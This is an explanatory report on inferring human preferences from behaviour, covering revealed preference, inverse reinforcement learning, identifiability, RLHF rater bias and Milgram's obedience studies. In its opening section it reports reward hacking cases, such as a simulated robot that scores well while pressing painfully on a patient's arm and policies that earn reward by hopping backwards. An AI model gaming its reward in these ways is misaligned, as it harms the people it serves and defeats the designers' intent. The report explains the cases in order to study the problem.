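# Inferring what people want from what they do when situations influence their choices

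## What has to be inferred, and the terms used

Preference inference is the attempt to work out what a person wants from a record of what they do. Economists have practised it for decades, mostly to forecast how people will respond to prices, taxes and regulations. Machine learning researchers took it up around 2000 to give artificial agents goals that match those of the people they serve. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both traditions and find that they have arrived at much the same mathematics. Both traditions also assume that people act to get as much as they can of something they value.

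The premise is often accurate enough to be useful. But circumstances such as the order of a list or the distance to a shelf also affect choices, even though, on the usual view, they don't change what the options are worth to the chooser. Such an effect is a *situational influence*. An observer who overlooks it will wrongly attribute the effect to the person rather than the circumstances.

Suppose a canteen customer, Ana, takes a slice of cake on 80% of her visits when the cake is by the till, but on only 30% when staff move it to the back of the room. An observer has recorded enough visits of each kind to rule out chance as the explanation. The observer knows how often Ana takes cake in each situation, but still has to infer whether she wants it.

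### Why builders of AI systems try to infer values

Inference is needed because builders can't simply write down what they want. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and somebody has to supply the function that turns its behaviour into reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) says that nobody knows how to write a reward for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg in terms of a robot's sensor readings. Simpler rewards can produce unwanted behaviour. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) says that rewarding the average speed of traffic could lead vehicles to block a highway's on-ramps. *RDA* (2026), a paper on automating the design of rewards, describes a robot that may learn to throw an object to its destination because it earns its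 reward mainly for getting the object there.

Experiments have produced cases similar to these two illustrations. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which language models write a reward function, train a simulated robot on it and revise it based on the result. One robot, trained to scratch a patient's itch, scored well on the benchmark's own reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. On walking and crawling tasks, nine of 67 trained policies earned over three quarters of the available reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. The researchers then scripted one robot to hop while facing backwards and another to rock in place, and both earned a comparable reward. Only two people did the rating, both from the research team, though most readers would agree with them about the hopping.

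A fuller description of the goal does not reliably help. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) asked Google's Gemini 3 to write reward functions for setting pandemic lockdown rules, dosing insulin and driving on a highway. The reward functions it wrote from an extremely detailed description of the objective were often no closer to the intended ones than those it wrote with no description. Stronger models may do better, but part of the difficulty would remain because people describing a task usually say what they want done and leave out most of what they would object to along the way.

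*Imitation learning*, an alternative to inferring what people want, trains a system to do in each situation what people did there. It needs no assumption that they acted well, but it reproduces their mistakes. A canteen robot trained to imitate Ana would put cake on her tray on 80% of visits when the cake stood by the till and on 30% when it stood at the back. It would do so even if she takes cake at the till against her own wishes, or misses cake at the back that she would have enjoyed. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, add that a system needs the reward, and not just the behaviour, to outperform people or work in surroundings that they never faced.

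Inference of this kind already works on large datasets. Rawat and Rust describe how Barnes and colleagues (2024) estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, including how people trade distance against traffic, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on those estimates improved route quality by 16–24%. Barnes and colleagues used *inverse reinforcement learning*, which computes a reward function from observed behaviour.

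### States, actions, policies, rewards and planners

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains the basic terms with a thermostat. The *state* is the circumstance in which the agent acts, here the room's temperature. The *action* is to switch the heater on or off. The thermostat receives a *reward* of 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. Its *policy* is the rule for choosing an action at each temperature. In this example, the designer writes the reward and the machine finds a policy.

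With Ana, we work in the opposite direction. There are two states, cake by the till and cake at the back, and two actions, taking a slice and leaving it. Her policy is how often she takes each action in each state, which the two figures, 80% and 30%, fully describe here. Her *preference* is a ranking of outcomes by how much she wants them. A *reward function* expresses that preference as numbers, one for each action in each state. For example, if she wants cake wherever it is, the reward could be 1 for taking cake and 0 for leaving it.

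Something has to connect what Ana wants with what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann call it the *planner*: whatever turns a person's reward function into their policy, with all the person's good sense, forgetfulness, false beliefs and bias. In symbols,

planner(reward) = policy.

The observer sees only the policy. A planner and a reward function that together produce it form a *planner-reward pair*, or a decomposition of the policy. Many pairs fit the same policy, and the task is to find Ana's. This is like knowing the product of two numbers and trying to find one of the factors. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that no amount of observed behaviour is enough by itself to separate preferences from irrationality.

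One more term measures what is at stake. *Regret* is the reward that a person loses by acting as they did instead of in the best way. For a policy π, a reward function R and a state s, Armstrong and Mindermann write it as

Reg(π, R)(s) = V\*(s) − V^π(s),

where V\*(s) is the total reward that the best policy can expect from s onwards and V^π(s) is the total that π can expect, both counted by R. In the canteen it is enough to count a single visit. Let leaving the cake be worth 0, and let taking it be worth 1 if Ana wants cake and −1 if she would rather go without. Ana's regret is then as follows.

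| Where the cake stands | How often Ana takes it | Average regret if she wants cake | Average regret if she would rather go without |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the till | 80% | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| At the back | 30% | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The rates in the second column are the data, and they are the same whichever reward function is hers. The reward function determines where her choices count as mistakes, which is mostly at the back of the room if she wants cake and mostly at the till if she does not.

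### Three assumptions under one name

To get from the policy to the reward, most work relies on the *rational-actor assumption*, which packs three claims together.

One assumption is maximisation, meaning that the planner aims for the action with the highest reward. This alone rules out very little, because an observer who can choose the rewards freely can describe almost any behaviour as maximising something.

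Another assumption is that errors are random. People make mistakes, but not in any consistent direction, so they still choose the better option more often. Researchers in the two traditions interpret this randomness differently. Economists, as Rawat and Rust explain, usually suppose that the chooser makes no error and responds to things the observer cannot see. For example, Ana knows how hungry she is today but the observer does not, so her choices look random to the observer. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning treat the randomness as part of how the person chooses, but the formulas are the same.

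The last claim is stability, meaning that what a person maximises stays the same across situations. Moving the cake, for example, does not change how much Ana values a slice.

Ana's two rates cast doubt on the stability of her preferences. Choosing cake 80% of the time fits a woman who likes it and errs 20% of the time, and choosing it 30% of the time fits a woman who would rather not have it and errs 30% of the time. But a stable preference with random errors can't explain both rates, because if one option is worth more to Ana wherever the cake stands, she must choose it more than half the time in both places. This is true even if she is more careless in one place, since extra carelessness moves a rate towards 50% but not past it.

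The observer can easily keep the assumption of maximisation by writing a reward function that ranks taking cake above leaving it when the cake is at the till, and below leaving it when the cake is at the back. The observer can also keep the assumption that Ana's preferences are stable, but must then give up the assumption that her errors are random and accept that something pushes her in a particular direction. She may want cake and forget about it when it is out of sight, or she may prefer to avoid it and give in when it is within reach.

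Alternatively, Ana may dislike the walk to the back enough to prefer no cake to cake with a walk, even though she prefers cake without a walk to no cake. In that case, she has made no systematic mistake. We cannot determine from observation alone whether the walk is part of what she cares about or an obstacle to getting it. To decide, we need a *normative assumption*, which is an assumption about what counts as a preference or as a mistake.

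### The same assumption in training from human feedback

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) applies this kind of inference to people's judgements about an AI system's output. Christiano and colleagues established its modern form on video games and simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. A program fitted a reward function to their choices while the agent trained to maximise it, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. Lambert divides the procedure for language models into three steps. Developers train a model to follow instructions, use people's choices between its answers to fit a *reward model* that scores any answer, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. RLHF is now one of several stages in training these models. It deals mainly with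 style and with preferences that are hard to quantify, while other stages use tasks whose results a program can check.

A rater who picks one answer over another is in Ana's position, with the pick as the action, and the two answers and the working conditions as the state. The standard statistical model, the Bradley-Terry model, treats this as maximisation with random error. It gives every answer a hidden score, and the higher one answer scores relative to the other, the more likely the rater is to pick it. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, object that it treats biased judgements as uniform noise, so the trained model can copy or amplify the bias. The stability assumption appears here as what Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, call the stable target, which means that each pick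 is treated as a noisy sample of one fixed probability. More data will cancel the effect of raters' moods and working conditions if these scatter picks evenly around that target, but not if many raters work under strain and strain shifts their picks in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but there is evidence that ratings can be unstable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found a rater who scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. They accept that assuming stability is reasonable where one answer is plainly better than the other.

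### Predicting Ana and acting for her

How much this matters depends on how the observer will use the result. A canteen manager deciding how many slices to order needs only Ana's policy, but an assistant that fetches her lunch needs her reward function.

In one planner-reward pair, Ana wants cake but tends to overlook it at the back of the room. In another, she would rather go without but tends to give in at the till. If the strength of each tendency is set suitably, both pairs predict exactly 80% and 30%, so the manager can use either to place orders. But the assistant should bring cake every day if the first pair is right and never if the second is. If it acts on the wrong pair, it loses a full point of reward on every visit. Ana's own choices lose less than that in either place, whichever reward function is hers, so copying them would serve her better than confidently acting on the wrong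 pair.

Further observation doesn't correct the error either. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that an observer who already knows the policy can predict every action, and so learns nothing from seeing more of them.

The problem leaves predictions unaffected only while the situations stay familiar. Suppose the canteen introduces an order form for the next day's lunch. The first Ana may well tick the box for cake and the second may well not, and the manager cannot tell from the old record which to expect. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) gives a formal example in which the observed agent is an AI system. Two models of the agent fit the same observations exactly but point to different decisions after an outside intervention. Economists infer preferences largely to predict choices in such unfamiliar situations. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily and with little variation,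 so past sales could not show what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022), whose work Rawat and Rust describe, therefore estimated what Danish car owners want and used those estimates to compute the effects of other tax rates.

Sales figures can test a forecast like this once the tax changes and buyers respond. The assistant has no comparable way to check its guess about Ana, because a tray with cake on it looks the same whether or not she wanted the cake.

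## Inferring preferences by assuming that people choose rationally

An observer who assumes that people choose rationally can use a well-tried procedure to infer their preferences. The observer first checks whether any stable preference could explain the choices. If one could, the observer uses how often people make each choice to calculate differences in reward. When choices have later consequences, the observer must also separate the immediate reward of a choice from the value of what follows.

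### Checking that choices are consistent

The economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 that preferences could be inferred from purchases. If a shopper buys bundle x at prices p when another bundle y would have cost no more, the shopper has *revealed a preference* for x over y. This condition is written p·x ≥ p·y, where p·x is the cost of x at prices p. The preference is strict if y would have cost less, because the shopper could have bought y and had money left over. A shopper who reveals a preference for x over y and for y over z has indirectly revealed a preference for x over z.

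The *generalised axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP, rules out contradictions among these preferences. If a shopper has revealed a preference for x over y, directly or through a chain, they must never buy y when x is strictly cheaper. The following two shopping trips break the rule.

| Price of an apple | Price of a pear | Bought | Cost | Cost of the bundle bought on the other trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
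| 1 | 2 | 3 pears | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 apples | 6 | 3 |

When pears were expensive, the shopper paid 6 for three pears, even though three apples cost half as much. When apples were expensive, the shopper did the reverse. No stable preferences can explain both purchases if the shopper always prefers more to less.

Sydney Afriat studied what a record without such contradictions guarantees in *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data* (1964), a discussion paper that became a journal article in 1967. In its modern form, given in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024), Afriat's theorem says that a consumer who maximises a continuous and increasing utility function could have produced the data if and only if the data contain no cycle of revealed preferences that includes a strict preference. "Utility" is the economists' word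 for what this report calls reward. The observer does not have to guess the shape of the utility function beforehand.

The theorem also comes with a recipe for building one. For each purchase i, at prices p_i and of bundle x_i, the observer looks for a utility level u_i and a positive weight λ_i such that, for every pair of purchases,

u_i − u_j ≤ λ_j p_j·(x_i − x_j).

Such numbers exist exactly when the data satisfy GARP. In that case, each observed purchase maximizes the function U(x) = min over i of [u_i + λ_i p_i·(x − x_i)] among the bundles the person could afford at the time.

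A shopper's choices can pass the test without showing which bundle they prefer. Suppose the shopper had instead bought three apples when apples were cheap and three pears when pears were cheap. Each time they spent 3, and the other bundle would have cost 6, so they revealed no preference between the two. With both weights set to 1, the inequalities require only that the two utility levels differ by no more than 3, so the shopper may prefer the apples, prefer the pears, or like both equally.

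Failing the test also doesn't prove that the shopper made a mistake. Their taste may have changed between the trips, or the observer may have misjudged what was on offer. GARP jointly tests whether the shopper maximises, whether their preferences are stable, and whether the observer has the right list of options.

The test is too coarse for Ana's choices. Even when the cake is always by the till, she takes it on 80% of visits and leaves it on the rest. The only stable ranking that allows both choices is a tie between cake and no cake, which doesn't explain why she takes the cake four times out of five.

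### Turning frequencies into differences in reward

To use such frequencies, economists add a random term to the reward of each option. Ana takes the cake if r(take) + ε(take) is larger than r(leave) + ε(leave). Economists usually assume that the random terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, in which a term falls below x with probability exp(−e^(−x/σ)), where σ is the scale of the noise.

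Write Δ for r(take) − r(leave). If the random term for taking happens to equal x, Ana takes the cake whenever the term for leaving is below x + Δ, which has probability exp(−e^(−(x+Δ)/σ)). We then average over all values of x. Substituting t = e^(−x/σ) turns the average into the integral of exp(−t(1 + e^(−Δ/σ))) for t from 0 to infinity, so that

P(take) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

With any number of options, the same steps give

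P(a) = e^(r(a)/σ) / Σ_b e^(r(b)/σ).

Economists call this the *logit rule* and machine learning researchers call it *softmax*. A person who follows it is *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning they choose better options exponentially more often. Their behavior approaches always picking the best option as σ shrinks towards zero, and picking at random as σ grows.

Run backwards, the rule gives the observer a reward difference for every choice rate p:

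Δ = σ ln(p / (1 − p)).

Someone who chooses an option 70% of the time therefore values it more than the alternative by σ ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85σ, where σ is the scale of the noise. In papers that use a "rationality" coefficient, equal to 1/σ, this difference is 0.85 divided by the coefficient.

The Gumbel distribution is popular largely because it gives this simple formula. Rawat and Rust call the assumption restrictive and point out that normally distributed noise, an equally natural choice, gives no such formula and requires far more computation. The formula is also known to make odd predictions when options are nearly identical. Ana's 80% means that taking cake has four times the weight of leaving it. If staff put out a second, identical slice and the observer counts it as a separate option, the weights become 4, 4 and 1, and the predicted rate of cake-taking rises to 89%.

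There is also some doubt about why anyone would choose this way. In the machine learning version, people get a bonus for the *entropy*, or randomness, of their policy, and Rawat and Rust see no clear reason why people should care about that. They point to a better-motivated derivation from 2015 by Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay, in which learning about the options takes effort, and a person who learns only as much as is worth that effort ends up with logit choice probabilities. That argument covers a single decision, and extending it to a sequence would mean tracking how the person's beliefs change.

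For Ana, the formula gives a reward difference of +1.39σ when the cake is at the till and −0.85σ when it is at the back. An observer who attributes the whole gap to the walk would conclude that walking to the back reduces her reward by 2.23σ, more than the slice is worth to her. But the figures would be the same if she merely failed to notice the cake there.

### Choices with later consequences

Many choices also affect what happens next. Suppose the canteen switches to a heavy cake that leaves Ana sleepy for the rest of the day. If she often declines it, she may dislike the cake, or she may like it but not want to be sleepy afterwards.

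The standard model for such cases is a *Markov decision process*. It adds two things to the states, actions and rewards: the probability p(s'|s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s', and a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1, by which the person marks down rewards that come one step later. The logit rule still applies, but to the total value of an action, now and later, rather than to its immediate reward:

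Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s' p(s'|s, a) V(s'), where V(s) = σ ln Σ_a e^(Q(s, a)/σ).

Here V(s) is the value of being in state s if the person keeps choosing by the same rule. The observer sees the choice probabilities and has to infer Q from them, then r from Q.

In 1964 the control engineer Rudolf Kálmán asked when one can recover the costs that a controller minimises by observing how it acts. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell brought the problem into machine learning in 2000 under the name of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). They assumed that a person acts optimally without error, but many different reward functions can then explain the same behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that a reward of zero for everything makes all behaviour optimal. The observed behaviour is also optimal if whatever the person did earns a positive reward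 and everything else earns zero. Ng and Russell chose the reward function with the largest *margin*, meaning the one under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the most.

Brian Ziebart and colleagues objected in 2010 that real demonstrations do not beat the alternatives so clearly, because people behave noisily and sometimes badly, and care about things that the observer has left out of the description. Their method, *maximum causal entropy*, starts from features that the observer can measure, such as slices eaten or minutes walked. Many policies produce the same average totals of those features as the person's behaviour does. The method selects the most random of these policies, to avoid assumptions beyond what the totals require. The solution is the logit rule above, with a reward that is a weighted sum of the features.

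To find the weights, a program starts from a guess and repeats three steps. It computes Q and V for every state, which gives a policy. It then calculates the feature totals that this policy would produce. Finally, it raises the weight of any feature that the person accumulates more of than the simulated policy does, and lowers the weight of any that the person accumulates less of. It stops when the totals match. In an early application to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, Ziebart and colleagues correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes they had held back for testing.

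Economists had reached the same model in a different way. In the 1980s John Rust extended the logit rule from single decisions to sequences, in what economists call *dynamic discrete choice*, and applied it to decisions about when to replace an engine. Rust's algorithm searches for the reward function that makes the observed choices most probable, solving the whole decision problem again for each candidate. Rawat and Rust describe maximum causal entropy as "nearly isomorphic" to this model. Maximizing the likelihood of the data gives the same weights as matching the feature totals. Machine learning researchers have gone further than economists in replacing hand-picked features with neural networks.

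Another approach, Bayesian IRL (2007), assigns a probability to each possible reward function and updates these probabilities using the observed choices. The result is a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single estimate. This represents uncertainty better when there are few observed choices, though the distribution depends on the initial probabilities.

All these methods need an assumption about what the person expects to happen. Most assume *rational expectations*, meaning that the person's beliefs about the consequences of each action match the real probabilities. If Ana avoids the cake because she wrongly believes it contains nuts, an observer who assumes that she knows the recipe will infer that she dislikes cake. Rawat and Rust report one case where researchers could infer beliefs instead of preferences. Professional tennis players presumably want to win, so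 Anderson and colleagues (2025) took the reward as known and used the direction of the players' serves to infer what they believed about their chances. They concluded that distorted beliefs explained why the players served less well than they could have.

### Learning route preferences from 110 million trips

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest published application of this approach. Each state is a stretch of road, each action is a turn, and each stretch carries a penalty. The model has about 200 million states and 360 million adjustable parameters. The researchers fitted it to 110 million trips by people using Google Maps navigation, after discarding any with loops, poor satellite signals or unusual length.

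The researchers compared their system with one that picks the fastest route, with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. The 16–24% improvement in route quality is a relative increase in how often the recommended route exactly matched the one the traveller took. For driving worldwide, the match rate rose from 43% to 50%. For mopeds and scooters, which the researchers could test only in a smaller set of cities, it rose from about 45% to about 56%.

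These are good results for prediction, but an exact match does not show that the route was best for the traveller. If a driver takes a slow road out of habit, that choice counts as evidence that the road is good. Some travellers may also have taken a route because the app had suggested it. Barnes and colleagues accept that their model will learn some rewards that do not reflect what users want.

Much of the improvement came from giving every individual stretch of road its own additional reward. In nine test cities, the hand-tuned system matched 42.7% of drives. A neural network that scored roads by general properties, such as length, surface and speed limit, raised this to 46.3%, and adding the individual rewards raised it to 50.3%. These rewards often compensate for errors in the map data. In Nottingham, the map data marked a road as private because of a gate that nobody ever closes. Drivers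 used the road anyway, so the model gave the gated stretch a large positive reward. This reward works well for predicting where people will drive, but reading it as a preference would wrongly imply that they like driving through the gate.

The researchers also varied the planner. Maximum entropy methods assume travellers weigh all possible routes to the destination, while simpler methods assume they consider only the best continuation after each turn. The best match came from a mixture in which the traveller weighs all routes for the next ten steps and relies on the single best route beyond that. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan this way, considering the near part of a journey carefully and the rest roughly. The mixture improved accuracy by only a small amount, less than half a percent relative to the next-best method.

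### What stays ambiguous when the assumption is true

Suppose the person does follow the logit rule, and the observer knows their exact policy, how actions lead to outcomes, and the discount factor. The reward function is still not *identifiable*, meaning that more than one reward function fits the data. This ambiguity is separate from the one that arises when the observer does not know how irrational the person is.

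Choice rates don't reveal the scale of people's rewards, because they depend only on reward divided by σ. Doubling the noise and every reward leaves the rates unchanged. If Ana takes cake on 80% of visits and a colleague takes it on 60%, Ana may want it more, or the colleague may choose more erratically. Prices can help. If a charge of £1 brought Ana's rate at the till down to 50%, a slice would be worth £1 to her, whatever the value of σ. But this measures how much she likes cake relative to money, and a pound may not matter equally to her and her colleague.

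A larger gap opens up when choices have later consequences. Pick any function h that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward function to

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s' p(s'|s, a) h(s') − h(s).

This is *potential shaping*, and h is the potential. Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that it leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and the same holds under the logit rule. The added terms cancel across steps, leaving only −h(s), which lowers the total value of every action in state s by the same amount. The person's choice depends only on the differences between these values, so it does not change.

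Road travel illustrates the cancelling. If every junction has a number, we can add to each road's reward the number at its far end minus the number at its near end. Along any route, the number at each junction between the start and the destination is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, so it cancels. The total reward of every route between the same two places therefore changes by the same amount, and the best route stays the best.

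The heavy cake shows why this matters for inferring preferences. Let γ be 0.9 and σ be 1. Suppose that Ana likes cake, with a reward of 1 for taking it and 0 for leaving it, and that a sleepy afternoon is worth 2 less to her than an alert one. Taking the cake is then worth 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8 compared with leaving it, so under the logit rule she takes it on 31% of visits. Applying a potential of −2 to the sleepy afternoon and 0 to every other state changes the reward for taking cake to −0.8 and makes the sleepy afternoon as good as the alert one. The new rewards produce the same behaviour, but they imply that Ana dislikes cake and doesn't mind being sleepy.

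| Reward function | Cake compared with no cake | Sleepy compared with alert afternoon | Takes the heavy cake | Takes a cake that causes no sleepiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | −2 | 31% | 73% |
| After shaping | −0.8 | 0 | 31% | 31% |

As the last column shows, the two reward functions lead to opposite forecasts if the canteen changes the recipe so that the cake no longer makes anyone sleepy. They would also lead an assistant to bring her different lunches.

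Cao and colleagues prove that if the noise scale and the dynamics are known, the only remaining ambiguity is potential shaping. Counting the unknowns makes this plausible. With n states and k actions in each, there are n × k unknown rewards. The choice probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves one free number per state, which is the value of h in that state.

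One member of this family takes no work to compute. Set the reward of each action to the logarithm of its probability:

r(s, a) = σ ln π(a|s).

The terms e^(r/σ) are then the choice probabilities. They add up to 1 in every state, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so V is zero everywhere. The future therefore doesn't affect the calculation, and the logit rule gives the same policy that the observer started with. For the heavy cake, the estimated reward is ln 0.31 = −1.17 for taking it and ln 0.69 = −0.37 for leaving it, a difference of −0.8, and the afternoon's reward is zero. This is the shaped reward function from the table, except for a constant added to both lunchtime rewards.

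*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) develops a practical method that starts from this trivial estimate. However, a good fit proves little when the observer can choose the rewards freely, because the logit rule can then reproduce any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability. The two shopping trips, by contrast, could at least have failed Afriat's test.

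### Pinning the reward function down

To get a unique answer, the observer has to add an assumption or find different data. Economists usually assume they know the reward for one action in every state, often by setting the reward for doing nothing to zero. This supplies the one missing number per state. The known reward determines the value of that action, the observed choice rates determine how much better or worse every other action is, and the remaining rewards can be calculated from these values.

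The assumption is easy to defend in some settings. Rawat and Rust describe work by Lee and colleagues (2026) on people who read serialised fiction. A reader who abandons a story gets nothing more from it, so a reward of zero for leaving seems fair. Where no single action has an obvious reward, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* shows that fixing an average reward over several actions works as well. In medicine, for instance, researchers could use records of how patients fared under standard care to set the average reward in each state.

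Assuming a wrong value can lead an observer to the wrong preferences without making the model fit the behaviour any worse. In the heavy cake example, the observer doesn't know how much Ana values a sleepy afternoon. An observer who assumes she values it as much as an alert one will infer that she dislikes cake, while one who assumes she values it 2 less will infer that she likes cake. Both conclusions match her behaviour exactly. Rawat and Rust therefore call this kind of assumption "far from innocuous".

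Researchers in machine learning have more often restricted the form of the reward. In 2018, Justin Fu and colleagues trained a network to split what it learned into a reward and a potential, so that the potential would absorb whatever depended on the surroundings. They tested the result on a simulated four-legged robot by disabling two of its legs after the network had learned the reward. An agent trained only to imitate the original movements failed completely, but one retrained on the extracted reward worked out a new way to crawl. The method's guarantee holds only if the outcome of each action is certain and the reward depends only on the state. Ana's choice between taking a slice and leaving it breaks the second condition if her pleasure comes from the act of taking it.

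Another remedy is to watch the person in a second environment. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are enough to determine the reward function up to an added constant, provided that the reward function is the same in both and that actions have sufficiently different consequences. Two different discount factors can serve the same purpose. In the canteen, the second environment could be the new recipe. If Ana's rate rises from 31% to 73% once the cake stops making her sleepy, the observer learns that she values the cake itself at ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. Under the old recipe the figure was −0.8. The difference of −1.8 must come from the afternoon, and dividing it by the discount factor gives −2.

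Two environments are "sufficiently different" if the only rewards that fit the behaviour in both are the true reward and its constant shifts. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains this in terms of shaping. Each environment has its own family of shaped rewards, and the observer cannot choose between rewards that belong to both families. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this condition into a test that a computer can run. The test arranges the transition probabilities of both environments in one matrix and checks its *rank*, the number of independent columns. For n states, the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2n − 1.

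Rolland and colleagues also found a common situation in which no number of environments is enough to identify a person's preferences fully. If part of the state changes regardless of what the person does, as the weather does, their actions never reveal how much they prefer one value of it to another. Ana may love sunny days, but her choice of lunch won't reveal this, because taking or leaving cake doesn't affect the weather. This gap doesn't matter for predicting her lunches, but it would matter to someone who wanted to advise her on whether to move south.

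The condition is also fragile in practice. An observer has to estimate the transition probabilities from data, and small errors can make two nearly identical environments pass the rank test. Cao and colleagues warn that the resulting estimates may be unstable. The more the consequences of the person's actions differ between the environments, the better, which is a reason to choose new environments deliberately.

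It is harder to ensure that the reward function is the same in both environments. Cao and colleagues' theorem allows for the possibility that it differs, since it concludes that a shared reward function is either fixed up to a constant or does not exist. If the till and the back of the room count as two environments, no shared reward function exists for Ana's original record, because no stable preference with random errors produces both of her rates.

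### Which predictions survive the ambiguity

An observer who can't settle on one reward function can still answer questions that have the same answer under every candidate. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that, in the environment where the observer watched the person, the difference in value between any two policies is the same for all the shaped reward functions, including the trivial estimate. In both rows of the table, when the heavy cake is on the menu, always taking it is worth 0.8 less per visit than always leaving it. An assistant could safely leave the cake behind without knowing whether Ana dislikes the cake or the sleepiness. The result depends on the assumption that she follows the logit rule, which also justifies treating her usual choice as the better one for her.

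The guarantee no longer holds when the consequences of actions change, or when we want to know what the reward function means. But Rawat and Rust cite work in economics showing that important classes of predictions about changed circumstances are the same under every reward function that fits the data. Rolland and colleagues give conditions under which a reward function fitted in two environments leads to the right policy in a third, even though the observer has not identified the true reward function.

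There is some direct evidence that such forecasts can succeed. Rawat and Rust mention two studies, by Todd and Wolpin (2006) and by Lee and colleagues, in which researchers fitted a model to the control group of a field experiment and accurately predicted how the treated group would change its behaviour. This was a demanding test because the researchers had not used the treated group's choices to fit the model. The results support using the assumptions to forecast behaviour in those settings, but they don't show whether the fitted rewards describe what the people wanted.

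*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* examines the opposite gap in the observer's knowledge. It assumes that the agent maximises a reward the observer can see, but that the observer knows only the beliefs about the world that the agent has learned from experience. Under these assumptions, the paper examines when the observer can rule out an action in a new situation.

Its main example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. In the observed population, 40% of patients have good blood pressure. Among these, A always succeeds and B succeeds half the time. The system then moves to patients who all take a second drug that gives them good blood pressure. It has no experience of how the other 60% of the original population would respond if their blood pressure were good, so it could believe that A would fail for all of them and B would succeed. On those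 beliefs, A succeeds for 40% of patients and B for 20% + 60% = 80%, so the observer cannot exclude that the system will choose B. If good blood pressure had been more common in the original population, the system would have had fewer responses to guess. With the same success rates, the paper's formula rules out B if more than two thirds of patients had good blood pressure to begin with.

Experience in several environments narrows the range of possible beliefs and makes more actions predictable. If the agent knows only that something has changed, the observer can't rule anything out. The same is true if the agent's real goal may be unrelated to the reward that the observer sees. Assuming some connection between the two lets the observer make some predictions again. In the medical example, the limits became only somewhat wider when success by the observed measure meant success by the system's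 own measure at least 90% of the time. In Ana's case the observer sees no reward, so these limits can apply only after the observer has correctly inferred her preferences from her choices.

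## How situations change what people choose

Ana's rates of 80% and 30% are invented, but experimenters have shifted real people's choices by that much and more. Many reported effects, however, shrank when researchers repeated the experiments with more participants. The size of a situational influence matters to an observer because a small one barely changes the preference they infer, while a large one can reverse it.

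### Obedience to an experimenter

In 1961 and 1962 the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers at Yale University that they were helping with research on memory. Each volunteer had to give a man in the next room an electric shock for every wrong answer, starting at 15 volts and rising in steps of 15 to 450. The man was an actor and received no shocks. Whenever a volunteer hesitated, the experimenter told him to continue, and ended the session only if he still refused after a fourth prompt.

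The famous percentages from Milgram's obedience experiment come from different versions of it. *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes a version in which the learner made no protest until he pounded on the wall at 300 and 315 volts. Of the 40 men who took part, 26 (65%) went to 450 volts. Fourteen Yale psychology students who had read a description of the set-up predicted, on average, that 1.2% would.

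In the version that became the baseline, the learner complained aloud and at 150 volts demanded to be let out. Even so, 25 of 40 men (62.5%) continued to the end, at 450 volts. Psychiatrists made their forecast for this version. According to *The Power of the Situation*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter, 39 psychiatrists predicted that 20% would continue past 150 volts. Milgram's *The Perils of Obedience* reports that they expected 4% to reach 300 volts and about one person in a thousand to reach 450.

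Milgram ran more than 20 versions of his obedience experiment, and the rate of obedience varied widely between them. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) collects the results.

| Version | Went to 450 volts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Participant reads the questions and someone else presses the switch | 37 of 40 | 92.5% |
| Learner protests from the next room (baseline) | 25 of 40 | 62.5% |
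| Learner sits in the same room | 16 of 40 | 40% |
| Experimenter leaves and tells the participant to carry on alone | 9 of 40 | 22.5% |
| Two other "teachers", both actors, refuse to go on | 4 of 40 | 10% |
| Participant chooses the strength of each shock | 1 of 40 | 2.5% |

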